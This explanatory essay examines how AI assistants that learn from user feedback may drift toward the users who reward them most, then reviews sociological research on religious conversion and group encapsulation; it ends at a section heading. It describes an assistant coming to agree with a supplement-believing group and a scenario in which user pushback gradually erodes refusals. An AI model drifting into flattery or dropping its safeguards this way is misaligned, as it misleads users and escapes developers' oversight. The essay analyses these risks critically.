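# How assistants that learn from user feedback can drift toward the users who reward them most

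## How does an assistant keep learning from the people who use it?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is built on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. What the model has learned is in its weights, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes as large sets of numbers that change slightly during training. Most assistants are released with fixed weights. In a continually learning assistant, the weights or stored memory keep changing after release in response to user feedback. This feedback is any reaction that serves as a learning signal, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji, an edit the user keeps, a complaint or a return visit.

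Developers have good reason to keep training an assistant on user feedback, because a frozen model becomes outdated and repeats mistakes that its users have corrected many times. But the users who react to an assistant are not a representative sample of all its users, and an assistant that learns from reactions may move with each update toward the outlook of those who react most favorably.

### Training on human preferences

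*Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), divides the making of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from worked examples how to follow instructions. Finally, in alignment, developers use human judgments of replies to push the model toward what people prefer.

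In that last stage, the model can be thought of as a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability. Asked about headaches, a policy might give one reply a 30% chance and another 2%, and training changes those probabilities. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. Since nobody can judge every reply, developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an unrated reply. The policy then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the kinds that score well. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the pairs.

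On its own, this procedure can push a policy into odd replies that happen to score highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, the reference policy, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The balance between reward and penalty sets the optimisation pressure, written as beta. The higher beta is, the further the policy moves from the reference to gain reward. For an assistant that keeps learning, the choice of reference matters a good deal, because a penalty measured from the original release limits the total change, while one measured from the previous round limits only the change in each round. Many small changes in the same direction can then still add up to a large one.

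### The supplement example

Suppose a thousand people ask the same assistant health questions. Fifty of them belong to an enthusiastic community that believes a certain supplement cures migraine. The other 950 don't believe it, mostly don't think about it, and seldom rate anything. Suppose also that the evidence does not support this belief, and that the assistant's replies make that clear at release.

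The fifty dislike those replies and complain about them. When a reply happens to mention that many people report relief, they press thumbs-up, write their thanks and come back the next day. They are a flattering feedback source, meaning a user or group whose approval is frequent and depends on the assistant agreeing with or validating them. They are acting in good faith, thanking the assistant for what looks to them like a good answer, but their thanks can change it in three ways.

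### Periodic retraining on collected reactions

In periodic retraining, the company collects chats and ratings, trains a new version privately, tests it and releases it. Nothing a user does between releases changes the model's weights, and that includes praising it in the middle of a chat, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

The big consumer assistants all learn from their users in similar ways. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT is trained further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and opting out covers only new conversations. But if someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation may still be used for training. The only new conversations from these users that can reach the model are therefore the ones they cared enough to rate. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model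 training* describes a similar policy for Claude, whose training data can include chats that users have agreed to share and material they submit through the thumbs button. Google (2026) says in its privacy notice for Gemini that it uses people's data to improve its services, including the generative models behind them.

It is much harder to find out how a rating changes a model. Neither of OpenAI's two help pages explains how much a rating counts, how long it takes to affect a released model, or whether a thousand ratings from one person count a thousand times. A thumbs-up might feed a reward model, or it might only help staff decide which conversations to look at. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy. Unless some anonymous label remains, this would also make it hard to notice if a handful of people had supplied most of the praise.

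Retraining changes the assistant for everyone who uses it. If the fifty believers skew the next version's answer about migraine, all thousand users get the skewed answer. The developer can undo this by restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025, but then loses any other improvements in the new version. Individual users can do much less. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, a conversation that a user deletes will not be used in future training, but deleting it does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

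Businesses can now run this kind of cycle themselves. In November 2026 Microsoft updated Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, so that experts can rate and comment on records of an agent's work, and those ratings guide repeated improvements, as Dotson reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (2026). This feedback comes from people the organisation trusts to judge, who are a rather different group from the users who choose to press a feedback button.

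### Frequent weight updates from live use

The same cycle can run so fast that the assistant is trained while people are using it. The signal is then mostly behaviour: whether the user keeps a suggestion, rejects it, or sends an annoyed follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how a newly trained and tested model was released as often as every five hours in the coding tool Cursor. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

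The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an extreme case, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it is no longer the model that safety evaluators tested. In one scenario, similar to the supplement case, users sometimes push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of those who do have a legitimate purpose. The assistant learns this pattern through training on user satisfaction and refuses less and less over thousands of interactions, without anyone attacking it.

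Live updates to a model's weights reach every user, as periodic retraining does, but they are harder to reverse. A developer who saves old versions can restore one, but it is hard to know which to choose when the change built up over hundreds of small updates and no version looks much worse than the one before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad pattern and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Live updates can also weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while teaching it something unrelated, because both are stored in the same weights.

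Few general-purpose assistants are known to work like this. According to the Oxford essay, continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models by January 2026 and was still some way off. In *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of learning from use, and guesses that regular weight updates will first take hold in high-volume work with clear feedback. It is unclear whether Grok learns from its users. Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to Grok 4.20 in March 2026 and asked users for feedback, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a shop's blog post and so a weak source. The upgrades could mean retraining on users' reactions, or just new instructions and bug fixes.

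### Stored memory with frozen weights

An assistant can also learn without any change to its weights. The system saves what a user tells it or corrects, and adds the relevant notes to the model's input when that user next asks something. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this in a loop. It asks a clarifying question before acting, acts on preferences retrieved from its memory of that user, and revises the memory when later feedback shows that the preferences have changed. On simulated shopping and object-handling tasks, it learned users' preferences substantially faster than agents without memory.

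ChatGPT has this kind of memory. OpenAI lets users manage it in the settings and offers temporary chats, which neither create memories nor train models. In the supplement example, a note that one believer takes the supplement daily and likes encouragement would affect that person's answers, possibly making the assistant agree more, but the other 999 users would see no difference. Deleting the note undoes the change. Gradient Flow expects memory and revised instructions to spread first, largely because they need few resources and people can inspect and reverse them. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that memory can replace live weight updates for most practical purposes, because such updates usually make a model lose what it had learned.

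Memory can still affect the weights, though. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, including any custom styles or conversation preferences. A reply tailored to one person can therefore get that person's thumbs-up and become training data for a model that everybody uses.

### Learning from what users write next

Feedback buttons capture only a small part of what users think. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Plain praise made up 1.25% of the messages. Another 26.51% were second attempts in which the user added a clarification, a correction or some other reaction, and that share rose to 83.15% after the fifth turn of a conversation.

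The team, based mainly at Meta, turned this material into training data in two ways. Where a user had objected to a reply, the model rewrote it in the light of the objection, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. Where there was no follow-up, the system summarised the user's past conversations into a short "persona", generated 64 candidate replies, and had a reward model pick the best and worst for someone with that persona. Ten human judges preferred the resulting models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. (Jin and colleagues put the letter beta on the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so a small beta in their paper means strong optimisation pressure.)

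Two of their side experiments bear more directly on drift. Training on rewrites without filtering out the poor ones gained only 2.5 points on their user-based test, against 23.4 with filtering, so raw reactions are a poor training signal. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. That comparison measured how well replies suited people and did not examine beliefs, but it suggests that learning from a narrow set of users reduces even ordinary user satisfaction. All the experiments used a fixed set of old conversations. The researchers expect major gains from a live feedback loop, which they did not build.

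Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. Their method, self-distillation, runs the same model over its own reply twice: once with the conversation as it stood, and once with the user's next message added as a hint. Each word of the reply then gets a score,

score = log (probability with the hint ÷ probability without it),

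and training makes positive-scoring words more likely and negative-scoring words less so. In one of their examples a user asks for YES or NO only, gets a full sentence, and complains. With the complaint in view the extra words become improbable, so training pushes them down. Unrelated follow-ups produce scores near zero and change little.

The method changes a model quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the updated model beat its starting point in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions. When the experimenters flipped the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed itself. These preferences were about style, and a belief about medicine may well change more slowly. Still, nothing in the method checks whether the user is right. The paper shows that under idealised assumptions the method maximises the hidden preferences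 of whichever user is talking, and warns that it does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. The believers in the supplement are not adversaries, so even a perfect filter for adversaries would let them through. The quick reversal offers limited reassurance because it depends on users giving opposing feedback, and the 950 rarely write in.

### When a change counts as value drift

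Value drift is a lasting change in what an assistant treats as good, true or important that its developer did not intend and would not endorse. Learning from users is supposed to change an assistant, so not every change is drift. A single odd reply does not qualify, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on the same day. Losing a skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, is not value drift either. Learning a user's preferred format is legitimate adaptation. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36.0% preferred concise answers and 49.9% expansive ones, and an assistant that learns which a user prefers does its job better.

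The harder part of the definition is what a developer "would not endorse", since no developer writes down every intention in advance. A usable test is whether the developer and a representative group of users would both endorse the change if they saw old and new replies to the same questions side by side. The developer's approval isn't enough, because a developer might be content with a change that keeps customers coming back. The group has to represent everyone who uses the assistant, including those who never rate replies, because the users who supplied the feedback would approve almost automatically. The old replies should come from the original release, because each small change might pass when compared with last week's version, even if the total change would not.

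Shorter answers for people who want them would pass easily. The drop in refusals from the Oxford scenario is harder to judge because many people would accept more help for security professionals, but far fewer would accept it for anyone who claims to be one. In the supplement example, a shared model that shifts from "the evidence does not support this" to "many people find that it works" fails, because neither the developer nor most of the thousand users would approve of the change. Memory needs the same scrutiny. An assistant can reasonably use a note that a user takes the supplement to check it against a new prescription. But if the note leads the assistant to assure the user of a cure, that is value drift, even if the user is delighted and nobody else sees the reply.

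The test is weakest on questions of fact. If 950 of the thousand had believed in the supplement, a representative group might have endorsed the slide and objected to any correction. The developer's veto would then help only if the developer had read the trials.

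## What draws people into the outlook of a group that welcomes them?

Religious conversion is one of the few settings in which researchers have watched people take on the outlook of a group that welcomed them. Conversion means a radical change of outlook and identity, which is more than joining a group, since people often join churches and clubs without changing their minds about much. In the 1960s and 1970s, small new religions in the United States won over young people whose parents found the doctrines bizarre, and sociologists wanted to know how. James Richardson recalls in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion* entry that many scholars had assumed something must be wrong with a person who goes looking for religion. Fieldwork shifted researchers' attention from converts' personal troubles to their friends.

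### The seven conditions

The theory that researchers cite most often came from a study of a single small group. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a West Coast community that expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name, but later work identifies it as the beginnings of the Unification Church in America, whose members followed the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. They observed the group from the inside from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had shown interest without converting. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

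Lofland and Stark picture conversion as a funnel. Everybody in America starts at the top, and each condition removes people until only a handful are left:

1. **Tension.** The person feels a sharp and lasting gap between life as it is and life as it should be.
2. **A religious approach to problems.** The person looks to religion for an answer, and not to therapy or politics.
3. **Seeking.** Ordinary churches have disappointed the person, who is now searching for something else.
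4. **A turning point.** The person meets the group just as an old plan has ended or failed, for example after a move, a lost job or a failed exam.
5. **An affective bond.** The person comes to like at least one member, or already does.
6. **Weak outside ties.** Nobody close to the person outside the group is in a position to object, or the objections have lost their force.
7. **Intensive interaction.** The person has daily, even hourly, contact with committed members.

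The first three conditions describe someone who has not yet met the group, while the other four depend on timing and on what happens after contact. Lofland and Stark hold that all seven are necessary and together sufficient, though their order can vary.

Six of the conditions produce a "verbal convert", who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. Intensive interaction then produces a "total convert", who gives the group time, money and labour. Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the movement to America (all the names are pseudonyms), had five verbal converts in the Pacific Northwest for many months before any of them committed fully. That happened after she moved into the house of two of them, a few dozen yards from the homes of two others. A convert whose faith wavered now had a firmer believer close by.

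### Accepting the opinions of one's friends

In the early Unification Church, converts usually formed affective bonds, or ties of liking or friendship, with members while they still doubted the doctrine. Lofland and Stark concluded that the last step of conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee recalled that during her conversion in Korea she could not agree with the message intellectually, yet felt at one with it spiritually. Lester, a graduate student, was still working through his objections some weeks after turning his life over to her.

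The doctrine also spread through existing friendships. Miss Lee first won over Bertha, a housewife. Bertha's friends Minnie Mae and Alice followed, as did Alice's husband Merwin and Merwin's workmate Elmer.

Attachments could also draw people out of the group. A newly married student had begun to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife tried to believe it and could not. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. Like the converts, he chose his company first and his beliefs changed slowly afterward. He stopped believing the message only months later.

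Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, suggest that a friend inside a group draws people toward its outlook by passing on information about it, making its message more credible, and making it awkward to dismiss that message unheard. They think conversion rarely happens without such a friend, though it involves more than agreeing with one's friends.

### How the model fared in other groups

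Snow and Phillips tested the model on Nichiren Shoshu, the American branch of a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half. They also analysed 504 testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which were detailed enough to show how the member was recruited and what they had believed before. Most of the model did not fit the evidence. Only 22% of those converts had approached life's problems religiously before they met the movement, and the researchers count the same 22% as seekers. Converts also did not need weak ties to outsiders. The movement encouraged members to look after their outside friendships, partly because every friend was a possible recruit.

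Snow and Phillips kept two conditions, affective bonds and intensive interaction, and argue that conversion to any group is highly improbable without both. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) reports that Snow and Phillips found only intensive interaction essential, but Snow and Phillips's paper names both.

Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including the original one. These were all the studies they knew of with enough information on the seven conditions, so they do not claim that the ten groups are typical. The table counts only the groups they gave an unqualified "yes".

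| Condition | Greil and Rudy: groups out of ten | Snow and Phillips: converts to Nichiren Shoshu |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 7 | About three past problems each, some noticed only after joining |
| Religious approach to problems | 6 | 22% |
| Seeking | 6 | 22% |
| Turning point | 5 | 72% mentioned an event that might count |
| Affective bonds | 8 | Present in all 15 core members studied closely |
| Weak outside ties | 6 | Not necessary |
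| Intensive interaction | 9, with no evidence for the tenth | Essential |

The count in the last row is uncertain. Greil and Rudy report intensive interaction in all ten cases in their text, but their table shows it in nine, with "no evidence" entered for the Mormons. One of those nine is also doubtful, because the group, which was waiting for UFOs to take its members to heaven, discouraged them from socialising. Greil and Rudy include it because it demanded that members make the group the centre of their lives, which is a rather generous reading of "interaction". Without it the count would be eight, the same as for affective bonds.

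The Mormons and the UFO group are also the two cases without affective bonds. Balch and Taylor (1977), who studied the UFO group in *Seekers and Saucers*, were puzzled that such bonds seemed unnecessary there. Snow and Phillips reply that the group's recruits already believed in a world of spirits and hidden truths, so joining did not convert them to anything. Greil and Rudy make a similar objection to the Mormon study, which contained no evidence that anybody's outlook had changed. Both replies are reasonable, but if researchers stop counting cases without bonds as conversions, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the importance of friends.

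Greil and Rudy found seeking and weak outside ties mainly among recruits to groups that the public looked down on and required a break with ordinary life. A respectable group can recruit through its members' everyday acquaintances, so people can come across it without searching. Greil and Rudy concluded that sociologists should stop looking for one fixed sequence of steps and instead study how groups organise contact among their members. They saw nothing specifically religious in the process.

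### Recruitment through friends and relatives

The best numbers concern how people first join a group. Friends had recruited 58% of the converts to Nichiren Shoshu, and relatives another 24%. Only two of the fifteen core members whom Snow and Phillips examined closely had joined through strangers.

Mormon records allow a sharper comparison because they include the people who said no. Stark and William Bainbridge published an analysis of them in 1980, which Stark later summarised in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*. Missionaries had dismal results when they knocked on strangers' doors, but people converted quite often when a Mormon friend or relative arranged and hosted the meeting. Part of that gap probably arises because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are already more receptive than those who happen to answer the door.

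Stark eventually stated the idea as a rule that people convert when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to everyone else. He also used it to explain why some movements stay small. A group that befriends lonely people gains members with few friends to bring in, so it must keep starting again with strangers.

In *Networks and Religion*, Everton calls recruitment through social ties about as close to a law as the social sciences have. He reports a similar pattern in New Age groups, among Venezuelan evangelicals and in violent jihadist networks, where one study found that 83% of members had joined through some social tie. He also lists exceptions, such as the Hare Krishnas, who required recruits to cut all outside ties and so could not recruit through them. One study found that China's illegal house churches drew many members from outside their existing networks, although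 another found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians had first met the faith through someone they knew. Lewis (2014), in *Sects & Stats*, adds that the main route into a movement can change as the movement ages, which researchers easily miss when they study each group at only one point in time.

Doctrine still has some influence over which religions people join through their friends. Stark noticed that Mormonism usually grows faster in Christian societies than in others, and that people who change religion tend to pick one close to the religion they grew up with. Most converts also had little or no religious commitment beforehand. Friends seem to have the most influence over people who are only weakly committed to other beliefs.

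### Why the evidence is weak

Most of what researchers know about conversion comes from converts, who describe it after it has changed them. One young man in Nichiren Shoshu remembered thinking he was "pretty cool" before he joined. After some months of chanting, he decided that his life had been "just a dead thing". Other members said they had not known they had problems until chanting solved them. A researcher who counted these troubles would conclude that misery leads to conversion, but the converts may have started to see their earlier lives as miserable only after they joined. McKinnon, rereading Lofland and Stark's theory in this light, points out that everybody revises their life story more or less continually and that converts do it more sharply.

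Turning points have the same weakness. Converts to Nichiren Shoshu mentioned divorces and lost jobs, but they seldom called these turning points. They used the term for moments of renewed faith, usually well after they had joined. For one woman, it was the day the movement's leader waved at her during a convention.

Personal troubles are common in the general population, so without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether converts were any worse off. Snow and Phillips cite a 1957 survey of American adults in which about 41% reported marital problems, 75% had trouble raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. The few studies with a comparison group give a mixed picture, according to Greil and Rudy's summary. Max Heirich found that Catholic Pentecostals reported no more tension than similar Catholics outside the movement. But Mark Galanter found that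 people at a Unification Church workshop scored lower on well-being than comparable non-members, and that those who went on to join had a stronger need for company than those who did not. If Galanter is right, friendship draws people in partly because some of them already want it badly when they arrive.

Researchers have examined friendship less closely than tension as a reason people join. A member who attends meetings several evenings a week will have friends in the group after a year, whether or not friendship brought the person in. More convincing evidence is that most recruits to Nichiren Shoshu knew their recruiter beforehand, since Greil and Rudy reasonably trust converts' memories of events more than their memories of feelings. But this evidence comes from the testimonies of committed members, published in a newspaper that the movement used to attract recruits. The testimonies leave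 out people who had a friend in the movement and heard its message but didn't join.

Many studies also assume that a group's members are converts. Snow and Machalek (1983) call this a "questionable assumption" because people belong to the same group in different ways and with different degrees of commitment. In one fundamentalist Christian household, only about half the residents thought that joining had changed their behaviour drastically.

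Lofland and Stark avoided some of these problems because they knew several of the converts before and during their conversion. But they built their model from the same small group of people it explains, so its good fit to them doesn't test it. They acknowledged this and warned that the model might not apply widely.

### Acting the part before believing it

The gap between joining and believing is clearest in the UFO group later known as Heaven's Gate. *Looking Behind the Scenes in a Religious Cult* (Balch, 1980) draws on the seven weeks Balch spent in the group in 1975, without revealing that he was a sociologist, and on his later interviews with 36 people who had left. The group's leaders, a couple who called themselves Bo and Peep, had attracted almost 200 followers. The couple expected members to give up their families, possessions and old habits of speech, and to spend hours each day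 "tuning in" to beings on a higher level.

Newcomers behaved like members almost at once. Nine other recruits arrived on the same day as Balch, and he could not tell them from longtime members because they had already picked up the jargon. They came to believe later, if at all. Each member had an assigned partner, and Balch's partner confessed to him that she had never felt in tune with the higher level. She still described the messages she was receiving at meetings, and the others were shocked when she left. A couple chosen to speak at a large public meeting left to spend the day before it tuning in, but saw a Robert Redford film instead. One of them, a former piano tuner known as one of the most devout members, kept his tools in the boot of his car in case the prophecy failed.

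Balch argues that people first learn to play the role of a convert, and that conviction develops later and rises and falls while they keep playing it. Several things kept members in the role. Recruits had given away nearly everything they owned and told their families they were leaving, so going home would have been humiliating and expensive. Doubters who stayed in the role could still be saved if Bo and Peep turned out to be right. Because the group discouraged talk of doubt, each member saw only the apparent certainty of the others. Balch admits that this apparent certainty often fooled him too.

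His interviews probably exaggerate the doubt, since people who have left a group have reason to remember that they never quite believed in it. But he saw some of the acting as it happened, and his partner confessed her doubts while she was still a member. It is less certain how far the finding applies to other groups, because this one set unusually detailed rules for members' behavior, and most of its recruits were experienced spiritual seekers, used to trying out a practice before deciding whether the beliefs behind it were true.

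By contrast, Lofland and Stark's verbal converts seem to have professed the belief long before they acted on it. In both groups, recruits usually became firmly convinced only after long and close involvement with other members, and neither their words nor their behaviour reliably showed whether they were.

### Warmth and praise toward recruits

Some groups plan how their members befriend newcomers. Nichiren Shoshu put each newcomer in the care of a junior group leader, usually the person who had recruited them. The leader was supposed to find out what the newcomer hoped for, visit them at home, answer questions, and "establish a warm and close relationship". The movement warned its leaders that a new member who lost this link was likely to drop out. According to a blog post, *networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), the Mormon church also gave its members written guidance, which told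 them to make friends with non-Mormons first, avoid or play down religion while they did so, and mention their own faith only later.

Planned warmth can be sincere. Stark describes Mormons who took an abandoned wife and her children into their home, or regularly took a former neighbour with Alzheimer's disease out for picnics. He watched people join after kindness like this had given them a good impression of the church. The kindness was real, and a newcomer would have had no reason to see it as a technique.

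Much less is known about praise. The term "love-bombing", often applied to the Unification Church of the 1970s, covers compliments, affection and constant attention alike. In their field studies, Lofland and Stark, Snow and Phillips, and Balch describe how members treated newcomers, but none of them measured praise separately from friendship or time spent together. Praise may well matter, because people like to be admired and tend to like those who admire them, but these studies don't show how much it adds.

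The UFO group is a useful test of whether warmth draws people in, because it offered recruits very little. It paired them with partners who were meant to irritate them into self-awareness, forbade sex, and frowned on small talk, yet people still joined and quickly conformed. Warmth therefore isn't needed to make people behave like members. Balch's research can't show whether a cold group could convert someone who didn't already share most of its outlook.

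### Later models and the active convert

By the late 1970s Lofland had come to think that his own model made converts too passive, and he urged students to examine how people "go about converting themselves". Richardson's encyclopedia entry describes a wider shift toward seeing recruits as people who compare alternatives and negotiate what they must do and believe. This view directly contradicts the popular theory of brainwashing.

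Rambo (1989), in *Conversion*, tried to account for both the convert's choices and the group's influence. His model has seven stages: context, crisis, quest, encounter, interaction, commitment and consequences. Context is everything around the person, from the political system to the family. A crisis may come from outside, but a powerful sermon can also create one by persuading listeners that they are sinners. In the quest, people look for an answer, some more actively than others, and in the encounter they meet someone who offers one. Interaction is closer involvement with the group, commitment is the decision to belong, and consequences are whatever follows in the person's life. Rambo expects people to move back and forth between the stages, and notes that most people offered a new religion turn it down.

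Rambo's stages are hard to test because almost any conversion would fit them. He offers them as a way to organise questions. Lofland and Stark, by contrast, claimed that nobody converts without all seven of their conditions, so a single clear exception could prove them wrong, and Snow and Phillips found many. The main advantage of Rambo's stages is that they include the recruiter, whom most earlier research had neglected. Rambo calls it a fundamental mistake to study only the convert, because each side affects the other, and missionaries can be changed by the people they set out to convert.

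## How does separation from critics hold a new outlook in place?

Someone who makes friends in a new group usually still has parents, workmates and old friends, and some of them will say that the group's beliefs are nonsense. How often the newcomer hears this depends partly on the group. In *Therapeutic Drug Communities as Social Cocoons*, Rudy and Greil (1981) use "encapsulation" for arrangements that keep newcomers from sustained contact with people whose opinions matter to them and who might discredit the group's outlook. They distinguish three forms.

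Physical encapsulation puts a barrier between newcomers and outsiders. Social encapsulation limits when and how newcomers meet outsiders, and has them spend most of their time with experienced members. Ideological encapsulation shapes what newcomers think of outsiders, so they discount a critic's objections even when they hear them.

A group can separate its members from outsiders without physically isolating them. *Stepping Out* (Collins, 2015), a thesis on people who had left fundamentalist Christian churches, gives the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members live among non-members but learn to spend less time with them. The churches in the thesis could not isolate their members physically, since most members had jobs or went to school. Instead, leaders advised them to mix with outsiders only to convert them, and taught that even Christians from other churches might corrupt them.

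### Life in the drug-treatment communities

Rudy and Greil looked for encapsulation outside religion, in American residential programmes for people addicted to narcotics. Chuck Dederich, a former member of Alcoholics Anonymous, started the oldest of these, Synanon, in 1958, and it became the model for most of the others, including Daytop Village. Rudy and Greil did no fieldwork and relied on published accounts, mainly a sociologist's book on Synanon and an anthropologist's on Daytop. They warn that some of the more personal accounts came from people with a stake in the communities' image.

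Daytop did not let newcomers see family or friends, talk on the phone, or exchange letters. At Synanon a newcomer could go for a walk or run an errand, but only with a senior resident. Odyssey House, a similar programme, gave each newcomer a "buddy" for the first 72 hours. Daytop also stopped residents from spending time alone, and required longstanding residents to seek out and befriend newcomers. It strongly discouraged newcomers from talking to each other, because they might strengthen doubts they shared.

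Daytop also told families to hang up if their son telephoned, to return unopened any letter he smuggled out, and, if he came home with stories of abuse, to tell him to "go back to Daytop, get lost" and slam the door. A resident who escaped would therefore find his parents siding with the people he had escaped from. The instructions explained away any complaint in advance as an addict's trick, so a resident with a true complaint would have struggled to be believed.

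The communities restricted outside contact because an addict's old friends were often still using drugs, and an evening with them could undo months of treatment. But the restrictions also kept out relatives who had noticed that the treatment was doing harm.

Inside, residents earned privileges by saying and doing what the community approved of. Some programmes assessed everyone weekly and gave better rooms, better jobs and more freedom to those who did well. Anyone who left a light on or seemed insincere could expect a loud public correction, or "pull-up". Worse offences brought a "haircut", in which other residents took turns shouting abuse while the offender stood silent. Daytop held about fifty of these a week. Residents had to report each other's offences, and keeping quiet about one got them into more trouble than committing it.

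Dederich told newcomers that they did not have to believe the community's teaching at first. They only had to act as if it were true, and he promised that it would become true. One Daytop resident recalled noticing a change after about nine months, when newer residents had begun to look up to them and older ones to expect more of them. Balch saw the same order of events in the UFO group he studied, where people acted like converts before they were convinced.

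Rudy and Greil think these arrangements made a change of identity more likely. That is plausible, but their material can't show how much the separation contributed, because Daytop's residents experienced isolation, close friendships, rewards and public humiliation all at once. Some had also chosen treatment over prison, which gave them a strong reason to stay and to say what was expected of them.

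### Sunk costs and status rewards

The communities made it hard to get in. Daytop might tell an applicant to telephone at an exact time, and to repeat this several times. Applicants who managed this might then sit for hours in a chair in a busy part of the house, forbidden to move without permission or to speak. An interview followed. In one that the anthropologist watched, residents called the applicant a liar for about an hour, until he admitted what they already believed about him. They then had him shout that he needed help while looking at each of them in turn. Once a community accepted someone, residents stopped the abuse and offered smiles, congratulations and often applause.

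Rudy and Greil call the applicant's time and humiliation so far a sunk cost. Neither staying nor leaving can undo them, so strictly speaking they are no reason to do either. But if he leaves, he has to accept that he endured them for nothing, and most people find that hard.

Status rewards gave residents something to look forward to. Everyone started at the bottom with jobs such as cleaning bathrooms, and people who arrived with a skill got unrelated work so that they had no head start. The communities ran their own businesses, including a restaurant and a removals firm at Delancey Street in San Francisco, so a resident who kept the rules could expect to become a supervisor or manager fairly soon. Few former addicts could hope for that elsewhere. Rudy and Greil borrow the term "side bets" for these benefits, which build up around a commitment and disappear if the person abandons it. They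 suspect that after a few years, acceptance, prestige and a job did more than anything else to keep people in the community.

On this account, the hold should be weakest at the beginning, when a resident has little to lose. The communities' own figures show that many people did drop out early. Most of those who finished treatment stayed on as professional ex-addicts, and Rudy and Greil conclude that the programmes had converted them more than rehabilitated them.

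### When separation matters

Many groups change people's outlook without separating them from critics. In the ten-group comparison, weak outside ties mattered mainly for stigmatised groups that demanded a new way of life, such as the Hare Krishnas. Greil and Rudy suggest two reasons. First, a person who gives up a job, a course and a family home loses touch with the people they knew there, whether or not the group intends it. Second, the more outsiders disapprove of a belief, the more often a convert who still sees them will have to defend it.

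Contact with friends and relatives helps conversion when they approve of the new outlook. Greil and Rudy take this point from James Richardson and Mary Stewart, who studied a Christian youth movement. It fits the respectable groups in the comparison, most of which did not interfere with outside friendships. Only one respectable group, the Church of the Sun, had converts who lacked close outside ties. This occult group, whose members were mostly middle-class, put little pressure on converts to drop anyone, and they seem to have had few close ties to begin with. People can therefore have nobody close to contradict them even when no one has arranged it.

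### How many people joined and stayed

The best evidence that outside ties keep people from joining a group comes from a study that tested recruits before they decided. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, followed people through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71% left. The 29% who stayed liked the group more and accepted more of its doctrine than those who left. In the end, 9% joined. The joiners accepted no more of the doctrine and felt no closer to the group than the people who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

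This avoids the main weakness of most conversion research, its reliance on converts' memories. But the groups were small. The sociologist Eileen Barker gives the size of Galanter's sample as 104, so the crucial comparison was between about nine joiners and some twenty late dropouts. The study also doesn't show how outside ties influenced people. Friends may have argued against the church, or people with friends may have had more to give up.

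Barker's own study was larger. For her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she followed over a thousand people who signed up for the church's residential workshops in and around London during 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did had left by their own choice within two years. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of the book, gives more exact figures, with 10% joining for more than a week and 4% being full-time members two years later.

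These workshops used a good deal of social encapsulation. According to Sexton's account of the book, members never left guests alone, gave them no time to reflect, withheld important information about the church and paid them constant compliments, such as telling Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Nearly everyone went home anyway, but 4% is quite a high yield for a course that began with a weekend, considering that full-time members gave up their careers and spent long days selling flowers in the street.

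The children of converts are an even harder test of separation, since they grew up inside the group. Barker reports that a large majority of the first children to reach adulthood in the Unification Church have left it. She writes in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that the boundaries around such groups tend to become more porous as later generations arrive and the groups adapt to the society around them.

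### The brainwashing dispute

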